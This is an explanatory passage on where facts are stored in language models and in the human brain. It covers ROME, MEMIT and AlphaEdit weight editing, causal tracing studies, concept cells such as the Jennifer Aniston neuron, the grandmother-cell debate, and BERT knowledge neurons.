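Meng and colleagues tested the proposal by trying to change facts in the weights of a middle layer, using a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The MLP layer's output is Wk, where W is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and k is the list of the neurons' activations. In ROME, k is the key and Wk is the value. This key is a pattern across all 6,400 neurons of a layer, whereas each of Geva's keys belongs to a single neuron. The layer stores the location of the Space Needle if the key at the end of the name produces a value that leads the model to output "Seattle".

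Suppose someone wants the model to output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location. ROME first runs the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averages the activations to get the key k\*. Next, it searches for a value v\* that would make the model output "Paris", penalizing changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". It then changes W so that k\* yields v\* while other keys yield nearly what they did before.

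The last step has an exact solution. Assume that training has chosen W to minimize the sum of the squared errors |Wkᵢ − vᵢ|² over all the pairs of keys and values that the layer stores. Setting the derivative to zero gives

WC = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

(kᵀ is k written as a row). The edited matrix Ŵ should keep the same sum as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*. This constraint adds a term with an unknown vector Λ:

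ŴC = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Requiring that Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ. No list of the keys from training is available, so the researchers estimated C, the covariance of the keys, from Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. If C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the change adds the new association and subtracts the old one. *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* likens the addition to Hebb's rule and the subtraction to the same rule in reverse.

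The edit is confined to one matrix, but in GPT-2 XL that matrix has about 10 million weights, and the edit slightly changes nearly all of them. The layer also uses those weights for its other facts. The new fact is therefore a distributed trace within its layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to which models initially assign low probability. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one for essentially every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects that share the true answer, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training on the false statement, also generalized fairly well, but it lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4%. Fine-tuning with a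 limit on the size of the weight changes affected similar subjects less but carried over to only 48.7% of paraphrases.

After one edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. The model had evidently stored more than a string of words. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing a model's output about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion takes a second edit.

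### Why other facts move

The formula also shows what an edit does to the facts that nobody wanted to change. For any other key k, the output becomes

Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The other fact shifts by a fraction s of the edit. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, s is the cosine of the angle between the two facts' keys. For example, if that cosine is 0.6, the other fact shifts by 60% of the edit.

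For example, a layer might have two neurons and output two numbers, the first favoring "Seattle" and the second "Paris". The edit changes the layer's output for the Space Needle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a difference of (−1, 1).

| Subject | Key | Cosine with edited key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
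| Starbucks | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The layer now also shifts the model's output toward Paris for Pike Place Market, even though nobody edited that fact. CounterFact tests related subjects because their keys are the most likely to overlap, and a test on randomly chosen facts would mostly miss the damage.

In ROME, the matrix C can reduce an edit's damage to facts whose keys lie in directions the model uses often, but it can increase the damage to facts in rarer directions. Suppose the edited key is (0.6, 0.8) and the stored keys vary more along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A fact with key (1, 0) then shifts by 21% of the edit, compared with 60% without C. A fact with key (0, 1) shifts by 110%, compared with 80% without C.

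A different kind of failure occurs when the denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is abnormally small, which makes the change to the weights enormous. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced a case that earlier researchers had identified, in which the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. They edited GPT-2 XL to output that China is in Antarctica. The weight change was three orders of magnitude too large, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose fiftyfold. Similar edits about Sri Lanka, which has two tokens, and about Germany in mid-sentence did not cause this damage.

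Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several adjacent MLP layers. As Park and Jo (2026) describe in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, MEMIT first computes what the hidden state should be after the last of those layers. It then edits the layers in order, with each supplying an equal share of the remaining change. The layers are again chosen by causal tracing.

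### Traced layers and editable layers

Meng and colleagues had another reason to think that tracing had found where facts are stored. When they tried ROME at many layers and tokens, it worked best at the last subject token, and the edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, near the tracing peak. But both results were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works best there, then facts that trace to different layers should also be easiest to edit at different layers.

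Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they calculated a tracing score at each layer, the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five adjacent MLP layers. They also edited each fact separately at nine layers and calculated a rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

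Many facts traced to layers outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT edit in GPT-J, but the edits still succeeded. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero.

One possible explanation was that tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing restores the true answer to a noisy prompt, while editing installs a false answer to an intact one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed editing tasks closer to tracing. The closest was fact forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer even though noise obscures the subject. For each task, they calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much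 from the layer and the tracing score together.

| Editing task | Method | Predicted from layer | Predicted from layer and tracing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Install a false answer, scored on paraphrases | ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fact forcing | ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

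The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, so there was little variation for the tracing score to predict. Paraphrase scores varied far more, but tracing still added only 2.4 points. Fact forcing produced the largest gain on rewrite scores, 3.2 points, so matching the tasks helped a little. Even with fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

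Hase and colleagues tested whether the facts were so widely spread that every edit hit part of them. On the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, the tracing score still added only 0.2 points. They also tested whether activations were necessary by setting them to zero instead of restoring them, and the size of the effect again failed to predict where editing would work. These results cover short statements in two models of up to 6 billion weights, and Hase and colleagues caution that larger models or other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

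### What a successful edit shows

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit in layer 6 therefore shows that layer 6 can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. A fact may also reach the output by several routes, which would make tracing an even less reliable guide to where an edit will work.

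Benz and colleagues found signs of such an override when they edited Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL. They converted the hidden state after each layer into word probabilities to see when the answer emerged. In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This single example was chosen to demonstrate a software tool, but it suggests that the edited model reaches its answer differently.

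The false-memory experiment in mice also does not show where the brain stored the link between box and shock, or where it would have stored a naturally acquired one. *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* compares ROME to a related experiment by Ohkawa and colleagues, who made mice fear a neutral place by activating hippocampal cells for that place together with amygdala cells for a shock. Unlike the mouse researchers, engineers using ROME know exactly which weights hold the false fact, because they put it there, but where the original fact was stored is still an open question.

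Causal tracing is still useful. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also, on average, the best token to edit at. Causal tracing identifies which hidden states affect the model's recall of a fact (causal localization), while ROME shows that editing the weights of one layer can change the fact (editable localization).

### Tracing newer models

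Newer models show the same average pattern that was found in 2022. Park and Jo found the early-to-middle MLP effect at the last subject token in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the traces on Gemma-2-2B and selected layers 3 to 10 for editing. In *Moir* (2026), the effect in Llama-3.1-8B was strongest in layers 2 to 8 and peaked at layer 4. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the largest model that Meng and colleagues traced had 20 billion weights.

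Park and Jo also studied masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order and can use the text on both sides. The effect appeared in the same place but was weaker. These models were less sure of their answers, which could explain some of the difference, so Park and Jo compared facts on which the paired models were about equally confident. The peak in LLaDA, a diffusion model, was still only 18–57% as high as in Llama-3. They concluded that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and tokens. How localized a fact appears may therefore depend partly on how the model learned it.

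For LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers). For Dream, another diffusion model, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers well past the point where tracing effects had faded. Even the LLaDA correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares curves averaged over many facts and cannot show that tracing one fact would find the best layer for editing that fact. Park and Jo therefore chose their editing layers by trying them all, while *Moir* still used tracing to choose them.

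Traces of individual facts are less stable than the averages. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. The traces therefore give three different layers for editing the same fact. The layer also depends on the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the same rules peaked in layers 13 to 15. Its editing method accordingly changes different layers for different forms of a rule.

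### From one edit to thousands

Side effects that are tolerable after one edit build up over many. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated fact in a random direction, by only 2% as much as it shifts its target. The total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 2,000 edits the unrelated fact will typically have moved about 89% as far as a single edit moves its target. In *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer in only 66% of cases after 2,000 successive edits with MEMIT. Its score on similar subjects fell from 89% to 52%.

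AlphaEdit limits the directions in which an edit can change the weights. It uses keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to find the directions in which those keys have almost no component, which together approximate the null space. If the columns of K₀ are the protected keys and P is the projection onto the null space, AlphaEdit replaces any change Δ to the weights with ΔP. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, the edited layer gives the same output as before for every protected key. With AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases after 2,000 edits, and its score for similar subjects was 68%.

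That is much better than MEMIT, but still 21 points below the original model. The example with Pike Place Market shows how such losses can occur. To protect the market's key, (0.6, 0.8), an edit may change the weights only along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). The full edit to the Space Needle is still possible, and the model still places the market in Seattle. But the output for Starbucks, which the plain edit did not change, now shifts 75% as much as the Space Needle's, in the opposite direction. The guarantee covers only the facts in the sample, and protecting them may cause larger changes to others. In practice the guarantee is also approximate, because the protected keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, and AlphaEdit treats very small components as zero.

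*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models rated the new answer as more likely than the old one only about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation. Llama-3-8B fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

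AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that the effect of a weight change reaches the residual stream unaltered. An editing method's success can apparently depend on design details unrelated to where a model's facts are.

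Some edited models also wrote incoherent text even when they scored well on the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this. The standard score would not reveal the problem either way, because it depends only on which of two answers is more probable under the model.

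## Neurons that respond to one person in the human brain

ROME's key for the Space Needle is a pattern across all 6,400 neurons of a layer. Some neurons in the human brain appear to be far more specialized. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known example, a neuron in an epilepsy patient that fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and at almost nothing else the patient was shown. Neuroscientists now use the term "concept cells" for human neurons that respond to a person or thing across pictures, names and voices. Journalists soon compared them to grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each stand for one person or thing and nothing else. If grandmother cells existed, knowledge of a person would be about as localized as it could be.

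### A theory, a joke and a doctrine

Jerzy Konorski and Jerry Lettvin had the idea almost simultaneously in the late 1960s, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Konorski proposed that "gnostic" cells, or assemblies of cells, at the higher levels of the cortex represent complex objects by responding to them. Lettvin made up a joke for his students at MIT, which Discover (2009) retells. In it, Alexander Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, goes to a neurosurgeon instead of a psychoanalyst. The surgeon has discovered several thousand neurons that respond only to a person's mother. He removes them all from Portnoy's brain, which deletes Portnoy's knowledge of his mother and cures his obsession with her, and then moves on to grandmother cells.

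Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 was less extreme, since a few cells together could represent a scene and no single cell had to represent a whole grandmother. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) quotes his claim that few neurons are active at the upper levels, "and each of these says a lot when it is active". *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* (Quian Quiroga) calls Barlow's version "cardinal cells".

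### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga's eight patients had epilepsy that drugs could not control, so surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The doctors chose the electrodes' positions for clinical reasons. Fine wires at the tips also recorded the firing of nearby neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and some neighboring cortex.

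In the first session, the patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers had chosen after an interview. The researchers identified which pictures had made a neuron respond, and in a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, six times each. To count as a response, a unit's firing had to exceed its average resting level by five standard deviations. A "unit" is either a single neuron or a few neighboring neurons whose signals the recording cannot separate.

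| Units | Number | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 100% |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 13% |
| Responded to different pictures of the same person or thing | 51 | 5% |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 | 0.8% |

The Aniston neuron was in the left hippocampus. It fired almost five times on average between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of Aniston alone appeared, and hardly ever at rest. The patient saw 87 pictures, and a threshold on the number of spikes separated the seven of Aniston alone from the other 80. Those 80 included pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, to which the neuron did not respond.

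Other units responded to more than appearance. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in that patient responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The unit seems to have responded to what the patient believed the building was. Later recordings also found responses to spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.

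### How many cells for one person?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found grandmother cells. Some units responded to two people, and a half-hour session could test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. They also argued that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing.

If each thing had exactly one cell, a recording session would almost never find a cell that matched one of its pictures. The medial temporal lobe contains about a billion neurons, and in the data that Waydo and colleagues analyzed, an average session recorded 42 units and showed 88 pictures. The expected number of matches per session would then be roughly 42 × 88 / 1,000,000,000, or about four in a million. In fact, an average of 7.9 units responded per session.

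Grandmother cells would still produce far too few responding units if each person or thing had many identical cells, as in Lettvin's story. Suppose someone recognizes 20,000 things and the lobe divides all its neurons equally among them, with 50,000 cells for each. If every picture shows a different thing, a session should yield about 0.18 responding units (42 × 88 / 20,000). Even *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, which argues that such cells would have advantages, concedes that "the hit rate for finding such cells seems too high".

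Waydo and colleagues estimated how many things a cell does respond to. They defined the sparseness *a* as the fraction of all the things a person can recognize that make a given neuron respond. If the experimenter shows S pictures, the probability that the neuron responds to exactly s of them is

P(s) = C(S, s) aˢ (1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

and C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. Suppose a neuron responds to one picture in 100. That result has a probability of 0.5% if the neuron responds to a single thing out of 20,000, but 37% if it responds to 200 of them. A neuron that looks perfectly selective in the laboratory may therefore respond to hundreds of things outside it.

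Waydo and colleagues estimated *a*, the fraction of neurons that respond to a typical picture. They started by treating all values of *a* as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on 1,425 units from 34 sessions, including the units that never responded. The most likely values lay between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, about five million neurons respond to a typical picture. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

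Their model assumes that all the recorded neurons are equally selective, which is probably wrong. At 0.54%, it predicts about 16 responding units per session, twice the number observed, but its prediction for the number of pictures that produce a response is close. The responses therefore seem to have been concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts.

Silent neurons are a bigger uncertainty. A four-wire electrode in one part of the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify only one to five per electrode. Waydo and colleagues note this gap and therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. But the silent cells also weaken the sampling argument, because a cell that fires only for one person would be silent until that person's picture appeared. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* suggests that very selective neurons may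 indeed almost stop firing spontaneously.

| Assumption | Cells per thing | Expected responding units per session |
|---|---|---|
| One cell for each of 20,000 things | 1 | 0.000004 |
| All cells divided equally among 20,000 things | 50,000 | 0.18 |
| The same, with 40 neurons in range for each identified unit | 50,000 | About 7 |
| Each cell responds to 0.54% of things | About 5 million | About 16 |
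| Observed | Unknown | 7.9 |

The third row is a rough calculation, because the ratio of silent to active cells near a human electrode is uncertain and some silent cells may never respond to anything. Still, it shows that sampling gives much stronger evidence against one cell per person than against 50,000 dedicated cells per person. Responses to more than one person are better evidence against dedicated cells, but only eight of the 51 units in the 2005 study responded to two people or things. Six of those eight were mixtures of several neurons, which could have included a separate cell for each person or thing.

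### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother cells in a 2009 article, which David Plaut and James McClelland criticized the following year. Much of their disagreement comes from their different definitions of "grandmother cell."

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland classify representations by activity. A representation is localist if each thing activates one unit and each unit is active for only one thing, and distributed if each thing activates many units and each unit is active for many things. The classification depends on which things one considers. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the letter units are localist with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words.

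In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers describes a theory in which a grandmother cell can be active for more than one thing. The neuron codes for the familiar category to which it responds most strongly, but it may respond less strongly to similar categories. The brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. In the reading model, the unit for "blue" becomes partly active when the model reads "blur", but it still codes for "blue".

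The Oprah Winfrey neuron also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The neuron takes part in representing both women under Plaut and McClelland's definition, but under Bowers's definition it may be a Winfrey cell that Goldberg partly activates. Both theories predict the same activity, so researchers cannot tell which is right by recording the cell's firing. They also cannot establish that a cell responds to only one thing, because they cannot test every possible stimulus.

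Plaut and McClelland suggest that Bowers's claim is really about where knowledge lies in the connections between units. Removing the unit for "time" from the reading model stops the model from treating "time" as a word, though all four letters still activate their own units. The knowledge that "time" is a word was in the connections of a single unit, even though reading the word activated many units. In the brain, too, widespread activity could come from either localized or distributed knowledge. Deciding between them would require a test of necessity, because recordings bear only on representational localization.

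The two sides also disagreed about the estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that *a* is a fraction of distinct things, so if each cell responded to just one, a value of 0.2% would mean the patient could recognize only 500 things. This objection works if the cells represent everything the patient knows. But Waydo and colleagues had considered another possibility, that the cells signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of perhaps several hundred things the memory system is currently tracking.

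Plaut and McClelland's deeper objection is that nobody can say what counts as one thing. Bowers can recognize the piece of toast he had for breakfast, although he had never seen that piece before, so he cannot have had a cell for it. If he has a cell for toast in general, that cell cannot distinguish toast with jam from toast with Marmite. Adding cells for subtypes doesn't solve the problem, because some further distinction will matter in some situation. If his brain instead had a cell for every piece of toast he had seen and used them all to recognize a new one, the knowledge would be distributed across many cells.

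Bowers answered that the theory covers only familiar categories. In his view, McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell identifies it, and its particular look could come from the set of cells active at all levels of the visual system. This addresses the supposed shortage of neurons, but it relies on a distributed pattern for the finer details. The remaining dispute is whether familiar people and things also have cells of their own.

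Chang and Tsao found that face-responsive neurons in the monkey visual cortex each measure one dimension of how faces vary, and that about 200 of them together identify a face. The monkeys were looking at unfamiliar human faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that this result does not refute grandmother cells, because nobody expects one for an unfamiliar face, and that the relevant test is familiar faces.

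### Co-stars and new pairings

Later recordings showed that the Aniston neuron also fired at Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in the television series *Friends*, but not at the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that responded to two actors from the *Rocky* films, Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Another responded both to airplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*

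Bowers's allowance for similar things does not easily cover an airplane and an actor. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think such cells link things the patient has experienced together. If two concepts share some cells, activating one can help bring the other to mind, as with Hebb's overlapping cell assemblies. They say new links can form within hours. When experimenters paired a picture that a neuron responded to with one it had not responded to, the neuron began to respond to both. In about half the cases, it responded to the new picture as quickly as to the old one. This suggests the cell's tuning had changed, since the response should have come later if the new picture had merely reminded the patient of the old one.

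Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that some of these neurons respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment showed each face only once and used a lenient threshold of two standard deviations, so many of the responses could have occurred by chance. The neurons that responded to single identities also took 438 milliseconds to respond, much longer than visual recognition takes. The delay is a good reason to doubt that these neurons perform visual analysis, but it does not show that personal experience made them respond to a particular pair of faces.

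How distributed the code looks also depends on what researchers try to read from it. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analyzed 721 neurons in 24 people and found that information about five broad visual categories was spread across many of the recorded cells. The same hippocampus can also contain neurons that respond to one person, just as the letter units in the reading model are localist for letters and distributed for words.

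### People or whole episodes?

Concept cells respond to an element of an experience, such as a friend or a café. Indexing theory predicts that there are also cells that respond to the whole episode of meeting that friend in that café. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023) looked for such cells. Sixteen patients imagined stories that linked an animal with two pictures of faces or places, and were later asked to recall the pictures when they saw the animal. Of 585 neurons in the hippocampus, 136 fired unusually strongly both when the patient learned a particular story and when the patient recalled it, significantly more than expected by chance.

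Some of those cells might simply have responded to one of the pictures, so in a second experiment with 14 other patients, the researchers showed the pictures repeatedly afterwards and excluded responses to individual pictures. Thirty-eight of 216 neurons still qualified. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the patients learned and recalled each story only once, and that no two stories tested whether a cell could distinguish two memories of the same person. Another difficulty is that Kolibius and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of such neurons between remembered and forgotten stories, after allowing for the smaller number of forgotten ones.

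In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons respond differently to the same person in two different stories. Nine patients learned and recalled the stories up to 15 times. Of 737 units, 33 responded to one of the people or places, and only one of those 33 responded differently in the two stories. None of the other 704 responded differently to the two stories while the patients were learning them. A decoder using the activity of all the units identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

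If 0.5% of neurons responded to any given story, about 14 of those 704 neurons should have responded to one of the four stories each patient learned. Episode cells must therefore be much rarer than concept cells, if the hippocampus has them at all. Rehearsed stories may also differ from events that happen once. Quian Quiroga is an author of both this study and the review that criticizes Kolibius, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

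The human results also differ from those in other animals, whose hippocampal cells often change their responses with the place or the task. In *Concept cells, the basis of our humanity*, Quian Quiroga told Ellipse that in 20 years nobody has found concept cells in another species, and that he believes they are unique to humans. If he is right, the cells that experimenters tag in frightened mice may be a poor guide to how people store facts about other people.

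In November 2026, Niediek, Reber and colleagues reported on the overnight activity of concept cells in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. Of the 1,415 units they recorded in 17 patients, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to its written name. The researchers made up a story for each patient from pictures that had already produced responses. When patients retold the story, the concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared, so recall alone had activated them.

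During deep sleep the cells became active together again, but not in the order of the story. Niediek and colleagues attribute this to the cells' preferences for particular people or things, which existed before the patient learned the story. These existing preferences also make it uncertain whether the cells are engram cells for the story. They fired during learning and recall, but recordings of firing do not establish that learning changed them. The order of events is probably stored in connections that the electrodes did not measure.

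### Recording without intervening

Nearly all the evidence on concept cells is correlational. No one in these human studies switched off an Aniston neuron to see whether the patient still recognized her, or activated one to see whether the patient thought of her. Experimenters have silenced tagged cells in mice, and they can silence an entity cell (a unit in a language model that responds selectively and consistently to one named entity). All the patients also had epilepsy, and their doctors decided where the electrodes went.

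If a surgeon could remove every Aniston cell from the medial temporal lobe, as the surgeon in Lettvin's story removed Portnoy's mother cells, a sparseness of 0.54% implies that about five million neurons would go. Each of them also responds to dozens of other things. If the brain assigned cells to concepts independently, an unrelated concept would lose only about 0.54% of its cells. The concept of Lisa Kudrow would probably lose more, because associated concepts share more cells. A memory can therefore be spread over millions of shared neurons and still be removable with little damage to most others.

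Even this operation might leave most of the facts about Aniston in place. After surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of patient H.M.'s brain, he could form no new memories. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he did about as well as healthy people on tests of general knowledge and meaning. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it was or who came. General knowledge seems to depend more on the front of the temporal lobe. When that area degenerates, patients lose the meanings of words and objects, while their memory for events stays relatively intact. Arruda and Quian Quiroga therefore treat concept cells as pointers to details stored in the cortex. A patient without any Aniston cells might still know that she is an actress but not remember which of her films they saw last week.

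## Neurons that respond to one fact or entity in a language model

Researchers have searched language models for neurons that express a single fact, and for entity cells, the nearest equivalent of human concept cells. In both cases they found neurons that influence recall, but it is much less clear whether those neurons store anything.

### Four neurons for the capital of Ireland

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that express a fact. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. Given the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every neuron at the position of the blank. If w̄ is a neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the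 activation is w, the score is

Score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. If the other neurons keep their values, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron were set to zero.

A high-scoring neuron might respond to the prompt's grammar or to one of its words rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored well on most of them, an average of 4.1 per fact. They adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the small number isn't a finding about BERT.

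Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

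Part of this follows from the method, which selects a neuron because raising its activation from zero makes the answer more likely. Silencing it should therefore make the answer less likely. Sentences from the web gave more independent evidence. The neurons were much more active when a sentence contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, than when it contained only the subject. For Ireland and Dublin, they were also more active for a sentence calling Dublin the capital than for one about enjoying a visit there, so they did not simply respond to the two names appearing together.

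Attempts to edit facts through these neurons had mixed success. Dai and colleagues changed the output weights of about four neurons to favor a new answer, which became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases. They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this doubled BERT's perplexity, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1%. But BERT predicted birthplaces poorly even before the erasure, with a perplexity of 1,450. Of the four relations tested, BERT predicted citizenship best, with a perplexity of 28, and erasure raised that by 37%, the smallest of the four increases.

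### Grammar neurons and reworded questions

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They found one BERT neuron for "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both". "Scattered" became less likely too, though it can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and only more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons reflect statistics about which words occur together, and that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

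The existence of grammar neurons is not by itself evidence against fact neurons, since the same layers could hold both. One could also argue that a fact in a language model is just a pattern linking "capital" and "Ireland" to "Dublin". A bigger problem is that the neurons' effects are often too small to change the answer, which usually depends more on the rest of the model. Silencing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form at most 5.2% of the time. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% drop would lower the correct answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, which may well still be the highest.

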